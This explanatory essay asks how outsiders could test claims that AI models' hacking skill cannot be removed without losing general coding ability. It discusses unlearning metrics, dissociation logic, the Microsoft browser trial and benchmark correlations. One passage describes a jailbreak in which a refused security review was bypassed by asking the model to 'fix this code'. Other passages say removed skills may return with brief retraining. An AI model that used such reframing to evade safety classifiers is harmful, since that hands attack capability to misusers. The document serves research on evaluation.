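# How outsiders could test a developer's claim that a dangerous skill is inseparable

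## What do developers mean when they call a dangerous skill inseparable?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. When a user directed it to, this general-purpose model could find unknown weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. Anthropic at first gave it only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could start repairing their software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They said the capabilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the improvements that made the model better at patching weaknesses also made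 it better at exploiting them.

The inseparability claim is that no developer can keep a dangerous skill out of a model, or remove it later, without a substantial loss of general competence. General competence here means performance on ordinary work such as software engineering, reasoning and long projects. Carlini and colleagues did not make this claim in the passage above, though a reader could easily infer it. They described how the skill arose and what else the same improvements did, not whether anyone could take the skill out again.

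Other developers have made similar claims, with varying confidence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) reports that general advances in the company's models "translate to capability jumps" in specialized fields such as cybersecurity. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a mid-sized coding model with publicly released weights, says more cautiously that models that code well "may also be capable" of automating cybersecurity tasks, for attack or defense.

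Some developers also build the skill on purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published seven weeks after the GPT‑5.2‑Codex announcement, presented the first model the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". Google followed in July 2026 with a security model based on its general Gemini 3.5 Flash. Paganini (2026), in *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*, described it as designed specifically to find, validate and patch weaknesses, and Google limited it to governments and trusted partners. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, justified it by the need for a capable and affordable model, since AI agents are getting better at finding flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The claim that nobody trained for the skill therefore needs to be checked for each model.

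### How a model comes by a skill

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the network predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text and code, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct fragments more likely. Nobody selects individual skills at this stage. The text includes security advisories and records of old flaws and their patches, along with recipes and case law, so the model learns some computer security unless the developer filters that material out.

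Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Part of it teaches the model to follow instructions and to decline certain requests. Another part is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a task many times, the program scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in the successful attempts more likely. Coding suits this method well because a test suite either passes or fails.

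Hacking also suits training that relies on automatic scoring. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that in a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must identify and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". A program can check the flag. Carlini and colleagues note that for flaws in how software handles memory, existing tools separate real bugs from imagined ones perfectly. A developer who wanted to train a model to attack could use these existing checks to score its attempts.

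This is why the word "explicitly" in Anthropic's statement matters. Training can range from targeted training, meaning tasks or data chosen to build one particular skill (here, a course of attack exercises), to a large set of ordinary bug fixes, some of which happen to close security holes. A developer who used only the bug fixes could truthfully write that nobody trained the model to hack, even though the model had practiced much of what hacking requires.

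Developers use the same kinds of task to measure models. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model receives a code repository and must write a patch that solves a realistic engineering problem. Cybench has 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. Since exercises like these test skills in isolation, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, also built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

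### Finding a weakness and exploiting it

"Hacking skill" covers at least two abilities, and an attack from scratch needs both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability discovery from exploit development. Vulnerability discovery is finding a weakness in software, for instance by reading through a program for lines that would let someone corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development is using a known weakness to cause unauthorized behavior, up to running whatever code the attacker likes.

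The gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it can be wide. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video-processing library, that human reviewers and fuzzers (programs that bombard software with random input) had missed for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn that flaw into a working exploit. The model also found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers of a cloud service apart, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

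The proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is real, comes in between. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out that it shows only that someone can reproduce or reach the bug, not that an attacker could do harm with it. They credit a newer benchmark, ExploitBench, with measuring the remaining steps. It splits exploit development into 16 capabilities and checks each one with a program.

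### Lacking a skill and refusing to use it

Offensive capability is a model's ability to carry out attacks, whether or not it is willing to. Developers usually restrict the willingness and leave the ability intact. For example, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's later models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems (classifiers) that detect and block dangerous requests, and gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners with fewer safeguards. When Anthropic writes that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities", it is describing what a user can get out of the product, although the weights still hold the skill.

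OpenAI took the same route with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical", meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It then describes how OpenAI trained the model to refuse. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving disallowed cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. None of this shows whether OpenAI could have built Astra without the dangerous skill.

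Conversely, a refusal can be mistaken for inability. When Meta's teams tested several open models on Cybench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on how to solve a challenge without taking the steps. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* calls these "soft refusals" and suggests that they may help explain the model's score of zero on the hard challenges. Anyone who cites a low score as evidence of inability first has to rule out such refusals.

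### Four claims under one name

With these distinctions in hand, the talk of skills that "come with" general progress breaks up into four claims.

1. *Origin:* nobody trained the model for the skill. It arrived with other improvements.
2. *Prediction:* as general competence rises from model to model, the skill will rise with it.
3. *Removal:* no developer can keep the skill out, or take it out, without giving up a lot of general competence.
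4. *Durability:* if a developer does take the skill out, a small amount of further training brings it back.

The removal claim is the inseparability claim in the strict sense, and the separation cost is the general competence lost in removing the skill. Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview combines an origin claim with part of the prediction claim. OpenAI's remark about capability jumps is a prediction claim, and the company bases its plans on it. OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it would evaluate each new model as though the model could reach "High", the level below "Critical".

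An unintended skill can still be removable. Suppose a model learns chess openings because some web pages in its pretraining text list them. The developer could drop those pages with little effect on the model's other skills. It is also possible for a skill to be trained on purpose and still be hard to separate. OpenAI deliberately trained GPT‑5.3‑Codex to find vulnerabilities, so the origin claim is false of that model, but the skill may by now be as hard to separate from ordinary debugging as if it had been unintended.

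One skill can also predict another across models even if a developer could remove the first without harming the second. Bigger models trained on more text tend to know more tax law and write better French because both skills benefit from size, but leaving out the tax law probably wouldn't make the French worse. A strong correlation between coding and hacking across models could arise the same way, or the two skills could use the same machinery. Determining which is true requires evidence beyond the correlation.

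A developer might use unlearning, further training meant to remove a skill from a finished model, to cut the attack skill with almost no loss of coding ability. An outsider might then restore the attack skill with an afternoon of additional training. The removal claim, that the skill can't be removed without harming coding, would be false of that model, but the durability claim, that the removal won't last, would be true. How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can download Meta's Code World Model and is free to train it further. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* assumes that a malicious user would lack the expertise to retrain it, and leaves tests of such retraining to future work. If a model stays on a company's own servers, outsiders can retrain it only as far as the company allows, unless they steal it.

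None of the developer statements quoted here is an explicit removal claim. The nearest is in OpenAI's post on cyber resilience, where the company says that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". That sentence is about a system of refusals, monitoring and access rules, and the harm it describes is to defenders rather than to the model's general competence. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, calls the use of language models in cybersecurity "inherently dual use", which likewise means that one skill serves two purposes. Such a skill can still be easy to remove, though removing it would end both uses.

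### Attack and repair as one act

The best case for inseparability can be made without relying on any developer's word. To repair a security flaw, a programmer reads the code, thinks of an input its author never expected, traces what the program would do with it, and sees that the result is dangerous. An attacker looking for a way in does the same things, and differs only in the next step. A model that couldn't do this would be a poor debugger, so a developer who removed vulnerability discovery would be removing part of what customers pay for. The request itself doesn't show which use is intended, since, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) observes, "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone about to patch a system or break into it.

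An episode in June 2026 illustrates the argument. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to suspend both models for all users for more than two weeks. Kahn (2026), in *Fix this code*, reported that the technique amounted to the three words of the title. Willison (2026) quotes the account of Katie Moussouris, a security executive who examined the finding. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or planted flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues, but it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and used a manual process of several steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches. Such a script generally has to trigger the flaw that the patch fixes. Willison comments that coding models exist to fix bugs, and that security holes are the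 most important bugs to fix.

Anthropic found that the episode had exposed little, since every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Its new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is what one would expect from the argument. But a classifier works only on requests and answers, and an overlap between what two kinds of user type doesn't establish an overlap inside the network.

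The argument for inseparability is much weaker for exploit development. Once a flaw is found, an attacker still has to turn a crash into control, get past the system's protections and often link several weaknesses together, none of which a defender needs to do to write an ordinary patch. Developers' own rules reflect this difference. Anthropic classes a request to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous and a request to build a chain of exploits as harmful. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version of Astra will review and patch code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits.

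Exploits do help defenders, because a working one proves that a reported flaw is real. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits. That makes the skill convenient for security teams, but it doesn't show that a model can't write good software without it.

Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor Anthropic compared with Mythos Preview, was good at finding and fixing flaws but had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits on its own. Cheng and colleagues saw the same split on ExploitBench, where every model could trigger the flaws it was given but few could build anything from them. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploit development, but that earlier models were already very good at discovery and the size of the advance there is uncertain. On curl, a widely audited program for transferring data, Mythos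 Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

Opus 4.6 was less capable than Mythos Preview all round, and exploit development may simply demand more of the same general ability. Opus 4.6's weakness at exploits therefore doesn't show that a developer could build a model with that weakness and Mythos Preview's general competence. Meta's tests on much weaker models give some support to the idea that exploit development depends on general ability. Four open models each solved only one or two of 12 exploitation challenges. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists the main reasons: the models lost their way in long sequences of steps, guessed when they should have used debugging tools, and could not devise techniques beyond the well-documented ones. Any developer working on a better coding agent will try to fix the first two problems, even if the training data contains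 no attack exercises.

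## What results would support or refute the claim?

An outsider can't test the removal claim until somebody says how much of the skill has to go and how much loss counts as substantial. Let D be a model's score on tests of the dangerous skill and G its score on tests of general competence, with D₀ and G₀ for the original model. A removal method m yields an altered model with scores D(m) and G(m). The target r is the fraction of the dangerous score that may remain, so r = 0.2 means that the score must fall to a fifth of what it was. The separation cost is then

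C(r) = the smallest value of G₀ − G(m), over all methods m tried for which D(m) ≤ r·D₀

The tester discards every method that left too much of the skill and, from the rest, picks the one that did the least damage. The method can be unlearning or ablation on a finished model, or it can be data filtering. For data filtering, the original scores come from an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data.

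A method that does little damage to the model but fails to remove the dangerous skill doesn't count as evidence against the claim. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares six unlearning methods, none of which does well on forgetting, robustness and usefulness together. One of them, RMU, kept 99.2% of the model's usefulness but did not effectively remove the target knowledge, so under the formula it is a failed removal.

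The formula covers only the methods somebody has tried. An untried method might reach the target with much less damage to the model's other abilities, so the least damage found so far is only an upper limit on how much is unavoidable. One method that reaches the target with negligible damage therefore refutes the claim for that model and that target, however many other methods failed. Failed attempts support the claim only to the extent that the people making them were skilled and tried hard, which may not be true of a developer with an interest in failing. The choice of training examples also affects the result. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes unlearning as a trade-off between forgetting and retention, and argues that a better selection of examples to forget and to keep can improve the whole range of available trade-offs.

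Test scores are noisy, so if a laboratory tries fifty methods and reports the best, luck has probably raised that method's score. The method needs a second test on new tasks before anyone calls the claim refuted.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model solves 60% of exploit-development tasks and 70% of software engineering tasks in a test. The testers set r = 0.2, so the exploit score must fall to 12%, and agree beforehand that a loss of 3 points or more on engineering is substantial. They try two methods, A and B, and both lower the exploit score to 12%. The engineering score falls to 58% with A and 64% with B, so the separation cost is 6 points, the smaller of the two losses.

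Removing the skill might itself have caused the 6-point loss, or B might do that much damage whatever skill it targets. To find out, the testers take fresh copies of the model and use each method to remove a harmless control skill, graphics programming. They chose it because the model also scored 60% on it and the training data contained about as much material on it as on the dangerous skill. They cut this score to 12% too.

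| Method | Engineering points lost when exploit development is removed | Engineering points lost when graphics programming is removed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 ± 2 | 11 ± 2 | 1 ± 3 |
| B | 6 ± 2 | 1 ± 2 | 5 ± 3 |

The margins are 95% intervals. If the two losses vary independently, the margin on their difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 3.

Method A does about the same harm whichever skill it targets, so the 12-point drop it causes is weak evidence about hacking in particular. Most likely the method is imprecise, but graphics programming may instead be as entangled with engineering as exploit development is. A second control less related to engineering, such as chess, would help to decide between these explanations. If removing chess also lowered the score by 11 points, the imprecise method would be the cause.

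Method B removes graphics programming with almost no loss of other skills, so it can take out a branch of programming cleanly. Its 6-point loss when removing exploit development then suggests real entanglement, and since the whole interval from 4 to 8 lies above the agreed 3 points, the result supports the removal claim. If somebody finds method C a year later, and it reaches 12% with a loss of 1 ± 1, the claim is false of this model after all. B's control result showed only that exploit development was harder to separate than graphics programming with method B.

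On a test of 500 tasks, a score of 70% has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 4 percentage points either way, which is more than the loss the testers are looking for. They can narrow the margin by using more tasks and giving both models the same tasks. They also need to repeat each removal several times, because one run can go badly by chance.

A control is only useful if the two removals are comparable. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) looks for separate damage to reading and writing in language models. It switches off one component at a time and measures the severity of the damage by how far the model's predictions move from their original values, a measure that favors neither skill. It still withdraws two of its statistics, one of them because a term that both scores shared explained the apparent link between them. A shared step could similarly make hacking and coding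 look inseparable. If both sets of tasks begin with installing the same software, a model that can no longer install it will fail at both.

### Choosing the tests and thresholds

The testers in the example fixed their thresholds before they saw any results. Otherwise a developer could call a 2-point loss substantial after the fact, and a critic could dismiss a loss of 8. The choice of threshold can change which method looks best. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) sets a limit of 10 on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text it was supposed to keep (lower is better). In one of the paper's tests, its own method left 46.83% of the target material leaking at a perplexity of 3.27, while a rival cut leakage to 38.13% but raised perplexity to 79.11. Without a limit, the rival ranks higher on forgetting. The paper calls its limit a practical guardrail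 and also reports the results without it, so readers can apply their own.

Some researchers combine the two scores into one. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), which tests removal of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, gives equal weight to the change in the target score and the average change in general scores. A combined score is useful for ranking methods, but it can be the same for a large removal with heavy damage as for a modest removal with little damage. Holding D at the target and measuring G is a better way to test the inseparability claim.

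The general tests in that paper were school mathematics, trivia and a broad multiple-choice exam, with no software engineering, so a method could badly damage a model's debugging and still pass. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) reports this kind of hidden damage. As harmful answers fell toward zero, the models lost a good deal of neighboring knowledge, while their scores on MT-Bench, a standard conversation test, stayed fairly stable. G therefore has to include the work most likely to suffer, which for hacking is difficult debugging and long programming projects. It shouldn't include exploit writing, because removing the skill would then lower G by definition.

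D is just as easy to get wrong, because a model may fail a test of a skill it still has. Before declaring the skill absent, testers need to try hard to bring it out, which is called elicitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines this as finding the score a model could reach with as much extra training, prompting or computing time as a motivated bad actor would put in. It also acknowledges that there is no clear point at which testers have done enough, because some further improvement is always possible. A measured D(m) is therefore a lower bound on the remaining skill, and weak elicitation makes it look as if removing the skill takes away less useful ability than it really does. This is the main way an apparent refutation can turn out to be false. At a minimum, testers should set the level of effort in advance and put as much into the altered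 model as into the original.

One test isn't enough to show that a skill is gone. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers switched off small sets of components to make models produce language like that of patients with particular disorders. They used two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. Only one of the 18 sets produced the intended disorder on both tasks. Similarly, a hacking skill that disappears on one benchmark could remain on another.

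Testers should also report how much removing each sub-skill harms the model's other abilities. Removing exploit development might do little harm, while removing vulnerability discovery, which overlaps more with debugging, might do more. A single "cyber" score would average the two, and a developer could then use evidence about discovery to defend the claim about exploits.

### Losing one skill and keeping the other

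Neuropsychologists have long argued over what a selective loss proves, because brain injuries are unplanned removal experiments. As Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010), the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber considered in 1955 how to interpret temporal lobe damage that impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. The damaged area might serve only sight, or it might serve both senses, with sight more easily impaired. Teuber therefore also asked for the reverse case, an injury elsewhere that impairs touch but spares sight. He called such a pair of opposite losses in different patients a double dissociation.

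A single dissociation, in which one ability is lost and another is spared, can mislead. The psychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. The patient doesn't have two reading systems, because rare words are just harder. Exploit development is also harder than most programming, so almost any damage to a model could eliminate that skill while leaving the model able to fix routine bugs. Someone who measured G with routine bug fixes would then conclude that the skill had been removed without affecting G, when the model had only become worse in general. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, compare the problem to a barometer whose needle sticks. A single dissociation is convincing only if the test whose score didn't change would have detected even a tiny loss.

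A double dissociation requires weaker assumptions, and a short proof in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* shows why. Suppose a single quantity p, such as general ability, determines both scores, so that D = f(p) and G = g(p), and neither score falls when p rises. If altered model 1 has a lower D than altered model 2, it must have less p. If it also has a higher G, it must have more p. Both can't be true, so no single ability explains the two scores.

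Testers have to compare the two models' scores on each test, as in the proof. Comparing each model's own two scores can produce a false double dissociation. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, imagine two patients who have lost 25% and 70% of the same mental resource. Performance on one task falls in proportion to the loss, while performance on the other stays high at first and then drops sharply. The patient with the smaller loss scores higher on the second task than on the first, and the other patient shows the reverse, though they differ only in how much they have lost. Damaging a model by degrees can reveal such curves. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) does this with five small models, deleting on average a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in one component at a time.

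Two well-known patients with opposite memory impairments show how this kind of evidence can count against a theory. After brain surgery, HM could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The leading theory until then held that memories reach long-term storage through short-term memory, which implied that KF's condition was impossible. The equivalent experiment for hacking would produce a model that writes exploits well but has become poor at ordinary software engineering. No developer would want to sell such a model, but it would be strong evidence against the idea that exploit skill is just general coding ability at a high level.

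Later critics have argued that even a double dissociation doesn't prove there are two separate systems. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), points out that one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, though everybody digests both with the same organs. A tiny component found only in each food is enough to produce the pattern. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), Plaut damaged a simulated reading network and found that random damage to a single pathway could cause trouble mainly with abstract words or mainly with concrete ones. Davies accepts that double dissociation isn't proof, but treats it as evidence that can favor one explanation over another.

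This criticism matters less for the removal claim than for theories of the mind. The claim is false if a developer can remove hacking and keep everything else, even if hacking shares 99% of its machinery with other skills and the method hits only the remaining 1%. A single dissociation is therefore enough to refute the claim, provided that G contains tasks as hard as the exploits. The reverse dissociation checks whether difficulty explains the result. Extensive sharing could still make the removal less durable, because a model that has lost only a small final component may need little training to rebuild it.

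### *United States v. Microsoft*

A court once had to decide a similar claim about ordinary software. In the mid-1990s, Microsoft saw Netscape's Navigator, then the leading web browser, as a threat to Windows' dominance, and began shipping its own browser, Internet Explorer, with every copy of Windows. The US government objected. According to the US Department of Justice, Microsoft asserted that Internet Explorer and Windows were "technically inseparable".

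On December 11, 1997, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to offer computer makers Windows 95 without the browser. Microsoft took this to mean that it must let them delete every file in the retail version of Internet Explorer, and, according to a filing by the US Department of Justice, told them that the resulting Windows "will not boot". Many of those files also served the rest of Windows, so this first test was method A from the invented example, a blunt removal whose damage showed little about the browser. Jackson then uninstalled the browser from Windows 95 in 90 seconds, The Independent reported. He challenged the company with the words "I want it refuted by Microsoft", which Blumenthal quotes in *Microsoft Excuses Don’t Click With Judge*.

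Windows 98 came without an option to uninstall Internet Explorer, and by then the dispute had grown into a full antitrust trial. The government's expert, Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, wrote a removal program with two assistants. Fellows reported from the courtroom that it was about 600 lines long. According to Felten's written testimony, the program deleted the browser's icon and main program file, changed the settings that told Windows to open certain files with Internet Explorer, and altered two shared libraries (files of routines that many programs use) so that Windows would call whichever browser the user had chosen. It left most of the shared code alone. Felten ran it on several computers, installed Navigator, and saw no loss of stability or function.

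In a videotaped demonstration transcribed by The Register (1999), Microsoft said that users could still browse the web in several ways after Felten's program had run, and that Windows now worked significantly worse. Both points matter for judging whether a separation worked. Felten testified that the program had worked with Microsoft's updates until the company received a copy of it, and Deseret News (1998) reported that the judge wondered aloud whether Microsoft had changed its product in response. Microsoft called the problem a coincidence and said that Felten's program deleted a directory the updater needed.

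In his November 1999 *Findings of Fact* for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Jackson sided with Felten. After the revised program ran on a machine with only Windows 98, none of the 21 ways of starting the browser that Felten had listed still worked. Windows ran slightly faster and needed about 20% less memory. Jackson discounted the slowdowns in Microsoft's video because the test machine had several other companies' programs installed. He also reasoned that Microsoft, which knew its own code, could easily do better than Felten had. Any harm that Felten's removal did to Windows was therefore an upper bound on the harm Microsoft's own removal would do.

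Microsoft's best reply was that Felten had hidden the browser rather than removed it, since nearly all of its code was still on the disk. Jackson answered that code does nothing until the computer loads and runs it. A program that stops the browsing code from ever running has removed the function, even if the code is still on the disk.

Jackson also found that Microsoft had created much of the entanglement itself. Beginning with a 1996 release of Windows 95, the company put browsing routines into the same files as essential system routines, primarily so that deleting those files would cripple Windows. In June 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding that the code was mixed. Microsoft had argued that the same code, not just the same files, served both purposes, but the experts had contradicted each other and the court saw no clear error. The court ruled that mixing the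 code and withholding the uninstall option were both illegal because Microsoft had not adequately justified either. It ruled for Microsoft on making Windows sometimes override the user's choice of browser, because the company had given technical reasons that the government had not rebutted.

In 2002, several states asked for an order requiring Microsoft to remove the code, but Microsoft's expert argued that Felten's experiments did not show this was feasible. The district court was concerned about the difficulty and the harm to other software makers. It required only that computer makers and users be able to remove access to the browser, which was enough for competition between browsers. The appeals court approved this in 2004.

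Hiding a dangerous skill may not be enough, and here the analogy between the browser and a neural network starts to fail. Nobody was trying to force the browser back onto computers whose owners had removed it, and Felten offered a way to reinstall it as a convenience. With a skill like hacking, the aim is to prevent its return. Microsoft found two ways to start the browser that Felten had missed. Jackson could treat these as oversights in a prototype, but a single oversight of this kind could let an attacker recover a dangerous skill.

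Software also comes in pieces that people wrote and can name. Felten could trace which routines served browsing, and an engineer can move a routine from one file to another without changing what it does. A network's weights are set by training and have no such labels, and many of them contribute to many abilities at once. Jackson's test for removal, that the relevant code never executes, has no direct equivalent for a network, because after most unlearning methods the altered weights still help answer ordinary requests. Testers therefore have to infer the loss of a skill from what the model can still be made to do.

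## Does general ability predict offensive skill across models?

Outsiders don't need access to any model to test the prediction claim, that offensive skill rises with general competence. Developers and evaluators publish benchmark scores for well over a hundred models, so anyone can check whether the models that do best on ordinary work are also best at hacking, and look for exceptions.

### Combining many benchmarks into one score

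A simple average of benchmark scores is misleading because models take different tests, some much harder than others. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory solves it by estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, so a correct answer to a hard question reveals more about a strong pupil than a correct answer to an easy one.

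Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar method to language models. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − d_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the model's capability, d_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α_b = 1, a model should score 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 95% at three units above, and 98% at four. A program finds the values of C_m, d_b and α_b that bring the predictions closest to 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Standard item response theory uses the answer to each question, but Ho and colleagues used the average score on each benchmark because question-level results are often unavailable.

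The research organization Epoch AI keeps an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A single number works fairly well because models tend to rank similarly on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean unrelated ones. The correlation was nearly as high for pairs from different fields as for pairs from the same field.

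### Early correlations with hazardous knowledge

Tests of dangerous knowledge follow the same pattern. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, built a general score for 26 chat models from 12 benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores along which the models differ most, and this one sum captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared it with results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Knowledge of cybersecurity had a correlation of 0.86 with the general score, biology 0.875 and chemistry 0.81. (The paper prints these as negative numbers because it counts less hazardous knowledge as a better result.)

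Those models are now old and weak, and a multiple-choice test can't measure exploit development. The amount of computation used in training predicted the cybersecurity scores just as well as the general score did. Biology scores also correlated with the general score at least as strongly as cybersecurity scores did, although knowledge of pathogens has little in common with the school mathematics and common-sense puzzles used to calculate the general score. Model size and the amount of training text probably explain most of both correlations.

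### Why a high correlation doesn't show inseparability

Two skills that both improve with time will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose a model's general score is G = t + u and its offensive score is D = t + v. Here t depends only on the model's release date, and u and v are quirks of the model that are unrelated to t and to each other. If t has a variance of 9 and each quirk has a variance of 1, the correlation between D and G is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9 across all the models, but zero among models released on the same day.

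Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test, citing a benchmark whose results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. A tester can reduce this effect by comparing only models released within a few months of each other, or by controlling for release date. But a well-funded developer may still be ahead in both general ability and offensive skill at any given date because it spent more on both.

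Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds. Hacking skill would be inseparable from general ability in the deep world, but in the contingent world a developer could stop working on it.

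The same analysis provides some evidence about which world we are in. The first principal component captured about half the variation in scores, with positive weights on the benchmarks that mattered most. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. It was called "Claudiness" because the models at the first extreme were all Claude models. Epoch AI took this as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

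The pattern has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds an advantage in software engineering in most generations of Claude, but the deficit in mathematics had shrunk to within a point in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. So skill in coding and skill in mathematics can diverge to some degree. Hacking is much closer to coding than mathematics is, so skill in hacking may not diverge from skill in coding.

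If every developer in the data trained hard on code and did nothing to keep hacking skill out, the data include no model whose developer tried to keep it out. A correlation between these scores then can't show how much general ability a model would lose without hacking skill, and no other statistical analysis of them can either.

### Offensive skill beyond what general ability predicts

The exceptions to the correlation are more informative than the correlation itself. A tester can find them by fitting a straight line to the scores of many models:

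D = a + b·G + e

The fitted numbers a and b give the expected offensive score at each level of general ability. The residual e is a model's actual offensive score minus the expected one. If the line is D = 10 + 0.9·G, a model with a general score of 60 should have an offensive score of 64. If it actually scores 75, its residual is +11, so it hacks better than its general ability predicts. The general score should exclude hacking tests, or it will partly measure the skill in question. The tester should also leave the suspect model out when fitting the line, because an extreme model pulls the line toward itself and shrinks its own residual.

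In June 2026 Epoch AI published a related analysis, which tracked offensive skill over time. Its index, the Cyber-ECI, combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most test exploit development or whole attacks, and only one is explicitly about defense. Mythos Preview reached its score about 7 months earlier than the straight-line trend since early 2025 would have, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from large jumps on a few tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, in which models have to turn known flaws into working attacks.

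The index is of little use for vulnerability discovery, because no benchmark of finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead looked at vulnerability records from 21 organizations, where the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model to search their software, so some of the rise may have come from more searching. According to the startup AISLE, some small open models also recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding one in a large program, but AISLE's result is still a reason to doubt that discovery jumped as exploit development did.

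### Comparing with general ability instead of time

A model could be 7 months ahead in hacking because it is 7 months ahead in everything. Its residual against general ability would then be about zero, and the jump would fit Anthropic's account of general improvements. Such jumps do occur. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the general index, which was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

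People disagree about whether Mythos Preview was such a case. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's capability measurements to Epoch's scale. Naam concluded that the model broke the trend for Claude models but not the trend for all developers, since Claude had only moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the analysis was meaningful. If Naam is right, general ability explains only a small part of the 7-month lead in hacking.

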